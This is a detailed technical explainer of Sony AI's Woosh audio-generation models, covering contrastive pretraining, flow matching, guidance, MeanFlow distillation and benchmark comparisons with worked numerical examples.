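CLAP stands for contrastive language-audio pretraining, a method that Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*CLAP*, 2022). Training moves each sound closer to its own description and further from other descriptions. After training on 128,010 sound-description pairs, their model classified the recordings in ESC50, a standard test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, by choosing the category whose description was nearest. It was right 82.6% of the time without training on the test's labels, compared with about 81% for human listeners.

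Woosh-CLAP's text encoder, RoBERTa-Large, has 24 layers, and its audio encoder, PaSST, has 12. PaSST cuts a spectrogram into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. During training, each encoder condenses its output into a single summary, which an added layer converts into 1,024 numbers that give the text's or sound's position in the shared space.

Sony AI trained both existing encoders further, and Elizalde and colleagues' experiments support this choice. Accuracy on ESC50 was 55.6% when they trained only the added layers, 64.2% when they also trained the audio encoder, 76.3% when they trained the text encoder instead, and 82.6% when they trained both.

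The training loss treats each batch as a matching exercise. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between sound i and text j, which ranges from −1 to 1. For each sound, the formula computes what share of the total score goes to the right text:

p(i) = exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)

A second share, q(i), does the same in the other direction, comparing text i with every sound. The loss for a batch of N pairs is then:

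L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ln p(i) + ln q(i)]

The *temperature*, τ, controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from near misses. Sony AI fixed it at 0.2, whereas Elizalde and colleagues let training adjust it.

Here is a batch of three, with captions from Hadjeres and colleagues' demo page and invented similarities:

| | "Starting a motorcycle" | "A crowd applauds" | "Emergency vehicle driving with siren on" |
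|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle recording | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Applause recording | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Siren recording | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Dividing the motorcycle recording's row by 0.2 gives 3, 0 and 2. The exponentials of these are 20.1, 1 and 7.4, which add up to 28.5, so the right caption's share is 20.1/28.5, or 71%. The same calculation gives the right captions for the applause and siren recordings shares of 94% and 84%. Repeating it for the columns gives the right recordings for the three captions shares of 79%, 96% and 71%. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six shares, which is 0.20. If all nine similarities were equal, every share would be a third and the loss would be 1.10.

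Most of the remaining loss comes from the 0.4 score between the motorcycle recording and the siren caption, so the next training step would mainly push those two apart.

Hadjeres and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, which must be a misprint because minimising their version would drive matching pairs apart. Elizalde and colleagues omit the same sign, although they correctly call the loss a form of cross-entropy, which includes it.

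Sony AI trained with batches of 448 pairs, so each batch had 448 matches and 200,256 mismatches. Larger batches did not improve the results. Sony AI took a random ten-second excerpt from each recording and converted it to PaSST's sampling rate of 32 kHz, so Woosh-CLAP learned nothing from frequencies above 16 kHz. The method treats some good matches as mismatches. If a batch contains two recordings of rain, the loss pushes each away from the other's caption.

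### Why the generator gets every word

A single summary is enough to find the right caption in a batch, but it is a poor guide for generating a sound. The summaries of "A dog barks, then a door slams" and "A door slams, then a dog barks" could be almost identical because both captions contain the same events. With an embedding for every token, the generator can draw on different words in different parts of its calculation. Each embedding also reflects the surrounding words, which helps distinguish a dog's bark from tree bark.

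Hadjeres and colleagues don't explain why they take these embeddings from the text encoder's second-to-last layer, and they don't report a comparison with the last layer. A likely reason is that the last layer feeds directly into the summary, so training shapes it for matching whole captions, while the layer before it may keep more detail about individual words.

Prompt wording can matter even when the meaning stays the same. Elizalde and colleagues' model classified 82.6% of the ESC50 recordings correctly when the prompt for each category was "this is a sound of [label]", but 78.6% when it was "i can hear [label]". Woosh is a different model and does a different task, so the size of the effect may not be the same.

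### The network that makes the sound

Woosh-Flow is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most large language models. Its design is based on the image model that Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) describe in *FLUX.1 Kontext*. One version of that model has 12 billion parameters, about 36 times as many as Woosh-Flow. Kontext can also take an existing image as input and edit it, while Woosh-Flow, as Hadjeres and colleagues describe it, takes only text and noise.

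The main operation in a transformer is *attention*, which lets each position in a sequence draw information from others. In Woosh-Flow, a position is either one token of the prompt or one of the 500 columns of the latent grid. For every position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys and uses the results as weights for averaging the values:

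output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps them from growing too large. Softmax then turns each row of scores into shares that add up to 1, as in the CLAP loss. A column near the start of a motorcycle clip might draw heavily on the token for "starting" and on the columns just before and after it.

Attention by itself ignores order, so Woosh-Flow uses *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score between two positions then depends partly on how far apart they are.

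The network has 12 blocks. Hadjeres and colleagues call the first six MultiStream and the last six SingleStream. In the MultiStream blocks, text and audio have separate weights and go through separate calculations. The SingleStream blocks join the two sequences end to end along the time axis and apply attention to the whole, so any word can influence any column of sound. They also run two calculations in parallel that the MultiStream blocks run in sequence. According to Batifol and colleagues, merging the steps this way makes better use of graphics cards.

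The technical report describes the first six blocks inconsistently. According to its section on Woosh-Flow, these blocks compute attention separately for text and audio, so the prompt would not affect the sound until the seventh block. According to its section on the video model, which started from Woosh-Flow's weights, the same blocks apply attention to all the sequences jointly. FLUX also keeps separate weights for text and images in its first blocks but mixes the two through attention. Woosh-Flow may do the same, in which case the prompt influences the sound from the first block.

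In Woosh-Flow's joint blocks, information passes from sound to text as well as from text to sound, so the network's representation of the prompt changes as it generates the sound. In Stable Audio 3, the text embeddings stay fixed, and the audio positions draw on them through a separate attention layer in every block.

### Learning to turn noise into sound

The network's task is to predict a velocity for each of the 64,000 numbers in the grid. The training method, flow matching, comes from Lipman (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. It starts with a real recording's latent, adds a grid of random noise and draws a straight line between the two:

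xₜ = (1 − t) · data + t · noise

At t = 0 the formula gives the clean latent, and at t = 1 it gives pure noise. In between, it gives a mixture. The velocity is the rate at which xₜ changes as t increases. Differentiating the first term gives −data and differentiating the second gives noise, so the velocity is the same all along the line:

v = noise − data

Training picks a recording, a noise grid and a value of t at random, computes the mixture, and gives the network the mixture, t and the prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the network's prediction, u, and the true velocity:

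L = ‖u(xₜ, t) − (noise − data)‖²

For example, suppose the data is a single number, 2, and the noise is −1. The velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. If the network receives this mixture and predicts a velocity of −2.4, its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36.

Generation follows the line in the opposite direction, from t = 1 back to t = 0. With a correct velocity of −3 and four steps of 0.25, each step adds (−0.25) × (−3) = 0.75, so the value goes from −1 to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2. In the technical report, the equation for this stage has a minus sign in front of the velocity, which is correct only if time is measured backwards, from noise to data.

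### Why one step is not enough

A single large step doesn't reach the data, even though every line is straight, because the network receives only the mixture and not the pair that produced it. Many lines cross at the same point, each with its own velocity. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, the prediction with the lowest expected error is therefore the average velocity of all the lines through that point.

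A slightly larger example shows the effect. Suppose the data consist of two equally common values, 2 and −2, and the noise follows a standard bell curve. A perfectly trained network starts from a noise value of −1. At t = 1, the mixture is all noise and contains no information about which data value it belongs to, so the best estimate of the data is their average, 0. The predicted velocity is −1 − 0 = −1. One full step would end at 0, which is not one of the data values. In a sound generator, the equivalent would be a blurred average of every sound that fits the prompt.

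Four steps of a quarter give a different result:

| Time | Value | Predicted velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | −0.89 | 2.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.44 | 2.23 |
| 0 | −2 | |

The value first moves towards the average, then turns around and ends at −2. By t = 0.5 the destination is almost certain, and the velocity almost stops changing. The path therefore bends mostly in the early, noisy part, even though every training line was straight.

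A prompt reduces this ambiguity because it rules out most sounds, but many different motorcycles still fit "Starting a motorcycle". *Stable Audio 3* describes also reducing it during training by matching the recordings in each batch with nearby noise samples, which makes the lines shorter and less tangled. In the example, this would pair 2 mostly with positive noise and −2 mostly with negative noise. Stable Audio 3's developers also concentrated training on intermediate and high noise levels. Hadjeres and colleagues describe no such pairing for Woosh-Flow, and they drew t evenly from almost the whole range, 0.001 to 1.

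### Making the prompt count for more

A generator trained in this way often follows its prompt too loosely. The usual remedy is *classifier-free guidance* (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced at Google. During training, the method removes the prompt from a random share of the examples, so the same network learns to predict with and without one. During generation, it runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference:

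guided velocity = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

This is the form in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025). Ho and Salimans write it as (1 + w) × with prompt − w × without prompt, which is the same formula with s = 1 + w. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 its effect is not exaggerated. When s is above 1, the result also moves away from what the network would produce without a prompt (*Generative Models*, 2026).

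Sony AI used a scale of 7 in its tests. If the network predicts −3 with the prompt and −2.8 without it, the guided velocity is −2.8 + 7 × (−0.2) = −4.2, so the prompt shifts the prediction by −1.4 instead of −0.2. The formula in the technical report swaps the two predictions, presumably another misprint, since at a scale of 7 it would steer the sound away from the prompt.

Guidance doubles the computation needed for generation because each step runs the network twice. It also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans measured this on small images, using a Fréchet distance like the one for audio, where lower is better. When the model was trained with the label removed from one image in ten, the distance was 1.8 with no guidance, 1.55 at a scale of 1.1 and 26.2 at a scale of 5. Over the same range, a score that is higher for easily recognised images rose from 54 to 260. Strong guidance thus produced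 clearer examples of each category, but the set as a whole resembled real images less. The colours also became unusually saturated.

Hadjeres and colleagues report no tests of Woosh-Flow at scales other than 7, so it is unclear whether that scale harms sounds in the same way. The trade-off matters to a sound designer who wants 20 different footsteps from one prompt. A lower scale would probably give more varied steps, but some might not sound like footsteps.

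### The solver and its cost

The simplest solver, Euler's method, works as in the four-step table. It multiplies the current velocity by the length of the step, moves that far and repeats. Where the path bends, each step ends slightly off it, and the errors build up.

Woosh-Flow uses a more careful solver called DOPRI5, short for Dormand–Prince. For every step, it samples the velocity at several points and combines the samples into two estimates of the next position, one more accurate than the other. The gap between them indicates the error. If it is too large, the solver discards the step and tries a shorter one. If it is very small, the next step can be longer. The solver therefore does most of its computation where the path bends, and the total amount varies from clip to clip.

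Sony AI set the relative tolerance at 0.001, so the solver accepts an estimated error of roughly a thousandth of each value. Hadjeres and colleagues report that this took about 70 steps per clip. Guidance doubles that to about 140 runs of the network, or *function evaluations*. *Stable Audio 3* tested Woosh-Flow on other prompts and reports a similar average of 72 steps.

"Steps" probably means velocity predictions here. A full DOPRI5 step needs six new predictions, and each takes two model runs with guidance, so 70 full steps would take about 840 runs. The total of 140 runs is consistent with about 12 full steps.

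Woosh-Flow uses fewer evaluations than the two models Sony AI compared it with, Stable Audio Open and TangoFlux, which each ran for 100 steps, or 200 evaluations. Sony AI chose those settings, however, and TangoFlux ran for only 50 steps in the Stable Audio 3 tests. The amount of computation per evaluation also varies between models. Woosh-Flow has about a third of the parameters of Stable Audio Open's generator, but it processes nearly five times as many frames for the same length of sound.

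A looser tolerance would reduce the number of evaluations but make the result somewhat less accurate. Sony AI reduced the number much further with Woosh-DFlow, which it trained to need only four evaluations.

### Five seconds at a time

Before training the generator, Sony AI removed silence from the recordings. A detector marked the stretches with enough energy to count as sound, and the software joined any that were less than two seconds apart. Each training example was a random five-second excerpt from one of these segments, also chosen at random.

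This preparation probably affects what Woosh-Flow can do. Short pauses remain in the training audio, so the model can learn the rhythm of footsteps or a dripping tap. Two thunderclaps separated by four seconds of quiet become two segments, so the model gets few examples of long pauses. Captions can also describe more than the excerpt contains. If a 20-second recording has the caption "A car approaches, stops and honks", the model trains on many excerpts that have the full caption but no honk. Many excerpts will also start or end in the middle of a sound. Hadjeres and colleagues don't explain how they filled five seconds when a segment, such as a single click or gunshot, was shorter.

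Training lasted 300 *epochs*, or passes through the data. If each pass took one excerpt from each recording, the public version processed about 155 million excerpts, or 215,000 hours of audio. Because the excerpts were random, a long recording yielded a different five seconds on nearly every pass. Sony AI also kept a running average of the network's weights, a common way to smooth out fluctuations late in training.

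Woosh generates five-second clips because every training excerpt lasted five seconds. The transformer's calculations don't rule out a larger grid, but Woosh-Flow was trained only on grids with no columns more than five seconds apart. *Stable Audio 3* notes that audio generators trained at one fixed length produce worse sound when asked for shorter clips. The paper's own models were trained on recordings of many lengths and take the requested duration as an input. A Woosh user who needs a half-second click has to generate five seconds and trim the result.

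The Stable Audio 3 tests, which held Woosh to this five-second limit, used recordings from the BBC's sound-effects archive. Of the 10,491 recordings the team selected, all two minutes or shorter, only 393 (under 4%) lasted five seconds or less, and only 15% lasted ten seconds or less. The archive includes many naturally long environmental recordings, such as weather and street noise, so these figures exaggerate the problem for someone who mainly needs impacts, clicks and footsteps. For a steady background such as rain or traffic, five seconds is far too short unless an editor loops the clip or joins several.

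## How does the fast version work in four steps?

Woosh-Flow runs its network about 140 times per clip because the path from noise to sound bends, and its solver can follow a bend only in small steps. Woosh-DFlow needs four runs because Sony AI trained it to predict how far the path goes over a long stretch, while Woosh-Flow predicts only the direction and speed at one moment.

### Why large steps miss

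A simple example is a number that changes with time as x = t². It starts at 1 when t = 1 (noise) and ends at 0 when t = 0 (sound). Its velocity is 2t, so it is 2 at the start. One full step at that velocity ends at 1 − 1 × 2 = −1, which overshoots the target by 1 because the velocity falls steadily along the path and the step uses only the starting value.

Smaller steps reduce the error but don't remove it. On this path, two steps end at −0.5, four at −0.25 and 100 at −0.01.

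Using the *average* velocity solves the problem. The number moves a distance of 1 in a time of 1, so its average velocity is 1, and a single step ends at 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, which is the target. A network that predicted average velocities perfectly would need only one step on any path, however curved.

### A trainable average

This is the idea behind MeanFlow, the method Sony AI used. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, define the average velocity u between an earlier time r and a later time t as:

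u = 1/(t − r) × ∫ v dτ, with the integral running from r to t

Here v is the ordinary velocity at each moment τ. The network takes both r and t as inputs, so it can predict a jump of any length. For example, on the path x = t², the average velocity is (t² − r²)/(t − r), or t + r. A jump from t = 1 to r = 0.5 uses a velocity of 1.5 and lands on 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, which equals 0.5².

Training on this definition directly would be far too slow, because computing the integral means solving part of the path for every training example. Geng and colleagues avoid the integral in a few lines of calculus. They first multiply both sides by (t − r):

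(t − r) × u = ∫ v dτ

Then they differentiate both sides with respect to t while holding r fixed. The product rule turns the left side into u + (t − r) × du/dt. The right side becomes v, the velocity at time t. Rearranging gives what they call the MeanFlow identity:

u = v − (t − r) × du/dt

For x = t², v is 2t and du/dt is 1, so the identity gives 2t − (t − r) = t + r, as before. The right side needs only the velocity at one moment and a derivative, so it can serve as a training target. When r = t, the last term is zero and the method becomes ordinary flow matching.

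The derivative takes some care. As t changes, the point on the path moves too, so du/dt has two parts:

du/dt = (∂u/∂x) × v + ∂u/∂t

For Woosh, ∂u/∂x is a table of about four billion entries showing how each of the 64,000 predicted numbers depends on each of the 64,000 numbers in the grid. A *Jacobian-vector product* (JVP) multiplies this table by v without building the table. In effect, it measures how the network's prediction would change if the grid moved slightly along the path and t changed with it.

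Geng and colleagues tested how much this term matters by deliberately computing it wrong. With the correct calculation, a small image model reached a Fréchet distance of 61 in one step. When they left out the change in t, the distance rose to 268.

The target includes the derivative of the network's own current prediction. Training treats the target as a constant at each update, which avoids differentiating that derivative again.

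### Why Sony AI used a teacher

Geng and colleagues trained their image models from scratch, with no teacher. Their largest model reached a distance of 3.43 with one run of the network and 2.20 with two. An older model of about the same size reached 2.27 with 500 runs. *MeanAudio* (2025) applied the method to generating audio from text before Woosh appeared.

Sony AI also tried training from scratch but gave up. Hadjeres and colleagues report that training was slow and the JVP took a lot of computation, even when they set r = t for a large share of the examples. They give no timings. Geng and colleagues report that the JVP took less than 20% of training time, but they used different software and image latents of only 4,096 numbers.

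Sony AI therefore trained the finished Woosh-Flow further as a student, with a frozen copy of it as the teacher. The identity stays the same, but v now comes from the teacher's prediction instead of from a random pairing of a recording with noise.

This probably gives the student a steadier target. In the earlier example with two equally common data values, 2 and −2, and a noise value of −1, the velocity of a single training pair is either −3 or 1. A network has to train on many such pairs before its output settles on their average, −1, whereas a well-trained teacher supplies that average immediately.

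*Improved Mean Flows*, by Geng, Lu and colleagues, later identified the original method's use of individual pairs as a weakness because it makes the training target drift as the network changes. Woosh's teacher removes the pairs from the target, but the target still includes a derivative of the student's own prediction.

### Building in the guidance

Woosh-Flow runs its network twice per step to apply guidance. Woosh-DFlow runs it only once because Sony AI applied the guidance to the teacher during training, so the student learns to predict the guided velocity directly. The guidance formula for this training stage has its two predictions swapped in the technical report. The released model responds to prompts, so the error is almost certainly in the formula and not in the code.

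During distillation, Sony AI drew the guidance scale at random from 1 to 9 and removed the prompt from one in ten examples. The printed loss formula omits the scale from the student's inputs, but the student must receive it somehow, because Hadjeres and colleagues chose a scale of 7 for their tests. Without that input, the student would learn roughly the average over the range, a scale of 5. The original MeanFlow is less flexible because it fixes one scale for all of training.

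Strong guidance can also cause problems when there are few steps. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) notes that it oversaturates a one-step generator's images without making them match the prompt better. With many steps, later ones can correct the excess. Geng and colleagues had more success by building guidance in during training. Their small model's one-step distance fell from 61 without guidance to 16 at a scale of 3, then rose to 21 at a scale of 5.

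### The teacher as discriminator

To improve the student further, Sony AI added an adversarial loss, as it had for Woosh-AE. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey from November, lists similar methods for generating images and video and for sharpening low-resolution pictures.

A MeanFlow student learns how the path behaves at one point at a time, and small errors can add up over a long jump. An adversarial loss scores the point where the jump lands. *SANA-Sprint* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for a fast image generator, and Sony AI modelled its adversarial training on that work. In two-step generation, adding the adversarial loss improved the image generator's Fréchet distance by 0.6, while dropping the other loss and keeping only the adversarial one worsened it by 3.9. Hadjeres and colleagues report no such comparison for Woosh, so the size of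 the benefit there is unknown.

The discriminator in Woosh is the frozen teacher with four small convolutional networks, called heads, attached to different layers. Training updates only the heads, which convert the teacher's internal activity into scores for how real a latent looks. The discriminator works entirely on latents, so training doesn't have to decode them, and it reuses what the teacher has already learned about noisy data. Sauer and colleagues introduced this arrangement for images.

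The discriminator compares noisy samples, and the amount of noise affects what it responds to. In Sauer and colleagues' experiments, low noise produced pictures that had realistic textures but made little sense as a whole. More noise made the pictures more coherent, but too much reduced fine detail.

Chen and colleagues produce these samples by having the student remove all the noise and then adding some back. In Woosh's pseudocode, the student instead goes directly from noise level t to a lower level r. The real sample for comparison is the original latent mixed with noise at level r.

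Woosh uses recordings as its real samples. Sauer and colleagues instead used images generated by their teacher model, which made the student follow prompts better. They also found that a separate distillation loss helped with real images but added nothing with generated ones. Woosh uses a distillation loss with real recordings, which is consistent with that result.

### One round of training

Hadjeres and colleagues set out the whole procedure as Algorithm 1 in an appendix. Each round goes as follows.

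1. The program picks a real latent and a grid of random noise.

2. It trains the discriminator, but only after the first 5,000 steps. It chooses two times, t and r, and mixes the latent with the noise at level t. The student jumps from that mixture to level r. The program also mixes the original latent and noise at level r, and the discriminator scores both results. Its loss is max(0, 1 − real score) + max(0, 1 + student score), so it has nothing left to gain once the real sample scores above 1 and the student's below −1.

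3. It freezes the discriminator, chooses new times and makes a new mixture at level t. The teacher predicts the velocity there.

4. The student predicts the average velocity from t to r, and the JVP gives its derivative.

5. The program calculates how far the student's prediction is from the one the MeanFlow identity requires. It limits each number in this error to between −1 and 1, which stops a few extreme values from dominating the update. The squared error is the MeanFlow loss.

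6. The student's average velocity also determines where its jump lands. The discriminator scores that point, and the adversarial loss is the negative of the score.

7. The program updates the student to reduce the MeanFlow loss plus 0.5 times the adversarial loss, then starts again.

The pseudocode includes the adversarial loss from the first step, but the discriminator's heads do not start learning until after step 5,000. Taken literally, this means the student trains against untrained heads for its first 5,000 steps. The actual training code may switch the adversarial loss on later.

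Sony AI ran this procedure for 50 epochs, compared with 300 for the original Woosh-Flow, and used a learning rate one-twentieth as high, so each update changed the weights much less. The student takes two time values as input, while the teacher takes only one. Before starting the procedure, Sony AI therefore spent 1,000 steps training the part of the student that encodes the two values to match the teacher's encoding of t, which helped keep the early epochs stable.

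### Generating in four steps

Woosh-DFlow starts from random noise at t = 1 and jumps to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Each jump is a step of Euler's method, with the average velocity in place of the ordinary one:

new value = old value − (t − r) × u

The technical report's distillation section also mentions the adaptive solver DOPRI5. That must refer to Woosh-Flow, since Woosh-DFlow's four predictions are too few for one full DOPRI5 step.

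One jump would be enough if the student predicted average velocities perfectly. Its predictions are approximate, so Sony AI uses four jumps and mixes in fresh noise along the way, with weights of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Hadjeres and colleagues don't give the formula that applies these weights. The noise is probably added before each jump, because adding it after the last one would leave noise in the finished sound. This would also explain why the first weight is 0, since the grid starts as pure noise.

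*Stable Audio 3* explains why its own few-step method adds noise to a half-finished sound. An ordinary solver carries an early mistake forward, because every later step starts from the wrong place. Fresh noise partly covers the mistake and lets the network fill in that part of the sound again. It also means that the starting noise alone no longer determines the clip.

| Model | Steps | Network runs per step | Network runs per clip |
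|---|---|---|---|
| Woosh-Flow | about 70 | 2 | about 140 |
| Woosh-DFlow | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Woosh-DFlow therefore cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 35. Taking fewer steps accounts for a factor of 17.5, and building in the guidance doubles it. The technical report's text gives the reduction as 100 to 4, but its results list 140 runs, not 100. The 100 may be a round number or left over from an earlier setting.

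The text encoder and the decoder still have to run once each, so generating a whole clip is less than 35 times faster. In text-to-audio tests by Hadjeres and colleagues, Woosh-DFlow scores worse than Woosh-Flow on every measure, though they call the loss of quality negligible.

Stability AI uses distillation only as a warm-up for Stable Audio 3. For 10,000 steps, the student learns to jump from any point on the teacher's path straight to the end, which produces sounds that lack fine detail. Stability AI then drops the teacher and trains the student adversarially against real recordings, with an added loss that rewards matching the prompt. The finished model takes eight steps, and at each one it predicts the complete sound and adds noise back at a lower level. The teacher used a guidance scale of 5 throughout the warm-up, so guidance is built in, but users can't adjust its scale as they can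 with Woosh-DFlow. *Stable Audio 3* argues that dropping the teacher lets the student surpass it. Woosh-DFlow also trains against real recordings, but its MeanFlow loss keeps pulling it towards Woosh-Flow's predictions until the end of training.

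## How good is its text-to-audio output beside other models?

Sony AI compared its text-to-audio models with two open models, Stable Audio Open and TangoFlux, using only automatic measures. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Audio, later ran its own test, which included listeners. Sony's Woosh-Flow beat TangoFlux on every measure of quality in both tests. It beat Stable Audio Open on some measures but not others. Listeners rated two of Stability AI's newer models slightly higher than Woosh-Flow.

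### What the automatic measures capture

The *Fréchet distance* (FD) compares a whole set of generated sounds with a set of real ones. A separate network, OpenL3 in Sony AI's tests, converts each sound into a list of numbers. Software then computes the average list for each set, μ, and a table of how the numbers vary together, Σ:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the two sets' averages are, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. If each sound were a single number, and the sets had averages of 3 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance would be (3 − 5)² + (1 − 2)² = 5.

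FD does not measure whether the audio matches the prompt. A model that produced applause for every motorcycle prompt, and motorcycles for every applause prompt, could still get a perfect score. FD is also sensitive to bandwidth, as *Unite-Audio* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in a comparison of recent models. At full bandwidth, Stable Audio Open has a distance of 89 and Tango 2, an older model, has 108. Converting all the audio to 16 kHz, which removes everything above 8 kHz, reversed the order, with Stable Audio Open at 74 and Tango 2 at 45.

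The *KL divergence* compares each generated clip with the real recording for the same prompt. PaSST, the network from which Sony AI built Woosh-CLAP's audio encoder, estimates how likely each clip is to contain each of several hundred kinds of sound. The divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the kinds, where p is the probability for the real clip and q the probability for the generated one. If PaSST gives the real clip 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "rain", and the generated clip 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33.

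A clip can match its prompt and still score badly on KL. If the prompt mentions only a dog but the real recording also has rain, a generated bark without rain counts as a partial mismatch. KL is also a weak measure of sound quality, since a distorted bark can still be recognisable as a bark.

The *CLAP score* is the similarity, from −1 to 1, between the prompt and the generated clip in the shared space of LAION-CLAP, an open model that works like Woosh-CLAP. It doesn't require a real recording for comparison. It measures whether the clip contains the right kind of sound, not how good the sound is. In Sony AI's video tests, some generated soundtracks scored higher than the real ones.

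Developers can also train a generator to score well on particular metrics. Shi and colleagues tuned their model with rewards based on CLAP similarity and KL. Its CLAP score rose from 0.502 to 0.534 and its KL improved from 1.21 to 1.11, but its FD worsened from 73 to 85. In *A Production-Oriented Framework for Evaluation of SFX Generation*, Desbos, Bahram and colleagues (2026) point out that sound designers often want variations on a particular recording, and that a text-audio score mainly shows whether a variation is in the right category, not whether it still resembles the original.

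### Sony AI's own test

The table gives the results Hadjeres and colleagues report for the public models. Lower is better for FD and KL, and higher is better for the CLAP score.

| Model | Network runs per clip | AudioCaps: FD | AudioCaps: KL | AudioCaps: CLAP | InternalSFX: FD | InternalSFX: KL | InternalSFX: CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woosh-Flow | about 140 | 109.1 | 1.599 | 0.372 | 282.7 | 2.248 | 0.375 |
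| Woosh-DFlow | 4 | 132.1 | 1.836 | 0.323 | 322.5 | 2.404 | 0.309 |
| TangoFlux | 200 | 131.9 | 1.700 | 0.347 | 378.1 | 2.729 | 0.225 |
| Stable Audio Open | 200 | 150.1 | 4.068 | 0.146 | 341.0 | 2.690 | 0.254 |

Woosh-Flow has the best score in every column, and its generator is the smallest apart from that of its own fast version. On AudioCaps, its FD is 17% lower than TangoFlux's and 27% lower than Stable Audio Open's. Its CLAP score is slightly better than TangoFlux's on AudioCaps and much better on the professional recordings of InternalSFX. TangoFlux is ahead of Stable Audio Open on AudioCaps but slightly behind it on InternalSFX.

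A model's FD scores on different test sets can't be compared, because each measures distance to a different set of recordings. Woosh-Flow's FD of 282.7 on InternalSFX therefore doesn't mean its output was worse there than on AudioCaps.

The technical report contains no listening test of the text-to-audio models, so there are no listener ratings to set beside these automatic scores.

### How even was the comparison?

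The public Woosh-Flow has an advantage over Stable Audio Open on the AudioCaps test because it was trained on AudioCaps clips. Stability AI trained Stable Audio Open only on audio from Freesound and the Free Music Archive. Evans and colleagues warned in 2024 that their model's scores might not be comparable with those of models trained on AudioSet, the source of AudioCaps.

They also found that Stable Audio Open struggles with prompts that join several sounds. Given "A man speaking as a crowd of people laugh and applaud", it produced a man speaking over faint noise, with no laughter or applause. AudioCaps has many such prompts. In their own test, the model's CLAP score was 0.29 on all AudioCaps prompts and 0.34 on those without speech or connecting words.

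Woosh-Flow's win over TangoFlux is harder to attribute to training data. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) trained TangoFlux on about 400,000 recordings from WavCaps, then on 45,000 AudioCaps clips alone for another 65 passes. In a final stage, they had the model generate five clips for each of thousands of AudioCaps training prompts, ranked the clips with LAION-CLAP, and trained the model to favour the best over the worst. TangoFlux was thus trained more specifically for AudioCaps than Woosh-Flow, for which AudioCaps made up only 9% of the training recordings. It was also trained directly on a measure closely related to the CLAP score.

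InternalSFX is the fairer of the two tests because none of the three developers lists the set's supplier as a source of training data.

Sony AI's settings may have favoured Woosh over TangoFlux. Sony AI used 100 steps and a guidance scale of 7. Stable Audio Open's developers use the same values, but Hung and colleagues run TangoFlux for 50 steps at a scale of 4.5. The stronger guidance might have made TangoFlux's output worse, though the extra steps should do no harm.

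Clip length also affects the comparison. Sony AI tested on five-second excerpts, the length Woosh-Flow was trained for, while TangoFlux can generate up to 30 seconds and Stable Audio Open up to 47. Some AudioCaps captions also mention sounds that fall outside the excerpt, and Woosh-Flow's training data had the same mismatch.

### What the fast copy loses

Hadjeres and colleagues write that distillation cuts the number of network runs "with negligible audio quality loss", but their figures don't support this well. On AudioCaps, Woosh-DFlow's FD is 21% higher than Woosh-Flow's, its KL is 15% higher and its CLAP score is 13% lower. These losses erase Woosh's lead over TangoFlux, which has almost the same FD as Woosh-DFlow and does better on KL and CLAP score. On InternalSFX, Woosh-DFlow is 14% worse than Woosh-Flow on FD and 18% worse on CLAP score, but it still beats both rivals.

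Losses like these are common when a generator runs in very few steps. *TinyAudio* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used a form of MeanFlow, to reduce a small model from 50 network runs to one. The model's FD, computed with a network other than OpenL3, rose by 30%. Woosh-DFlow does well by that standard, and it reaches TangoFlux's FD with four runs instead of 200. But a sound designer choosing between the two Woosh models should expect some difference in the results.

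### Stability AI's test with listeners

*Stable Audio 3* contains the most informative outside test of Woosh. The paper compares its own product with competitors, so the choices made in the test need a closer look than usual.

The researchers took 393 recordings of up to five seconds from the BBC's sound-effects archive and used their descriptions as prompts. They rejected AudioCaps because its recordings lack high frequencies. Fourteen people rated samples for overall quality, which covers realism and freedom from flaws, and for how well the sound matched the text. The ratings followed the Mean Opinion Score method, which normally uses a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured generation time on an H200, an Nvidia processor for data centres.

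The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) in the table uses the same formula as Sony AI's FD, but with embeddings from LAION-CLAP instead of OpenL3, so the two scores are on different scales. The last three rows are Stable Audio 3 models. Stability AI has released the weights of the small and medium ones but not the large one.

| Model | FAD (lower is better) | CLAP score | Overall quality | Match to text | Time per clip |
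|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 0.760 | 0.179 | 2.35 ± 1.04 | 3.25 ± 1.37 | 1.90 s |
| Woosh-DFlow | 0.619 | 0.228 | 3.10 ± 1.25 | 3.20 ± 1.64 | 0.06 s |
| Woosh-Flow | 0.580 | 0.277 | 3.45 ± 1.19 | 3.80 ± 1.28 | 1.92 s |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.501 | 0.263 | 2.95 ± 1.32 | 3.30 ± 1.30 | 12.30 s |
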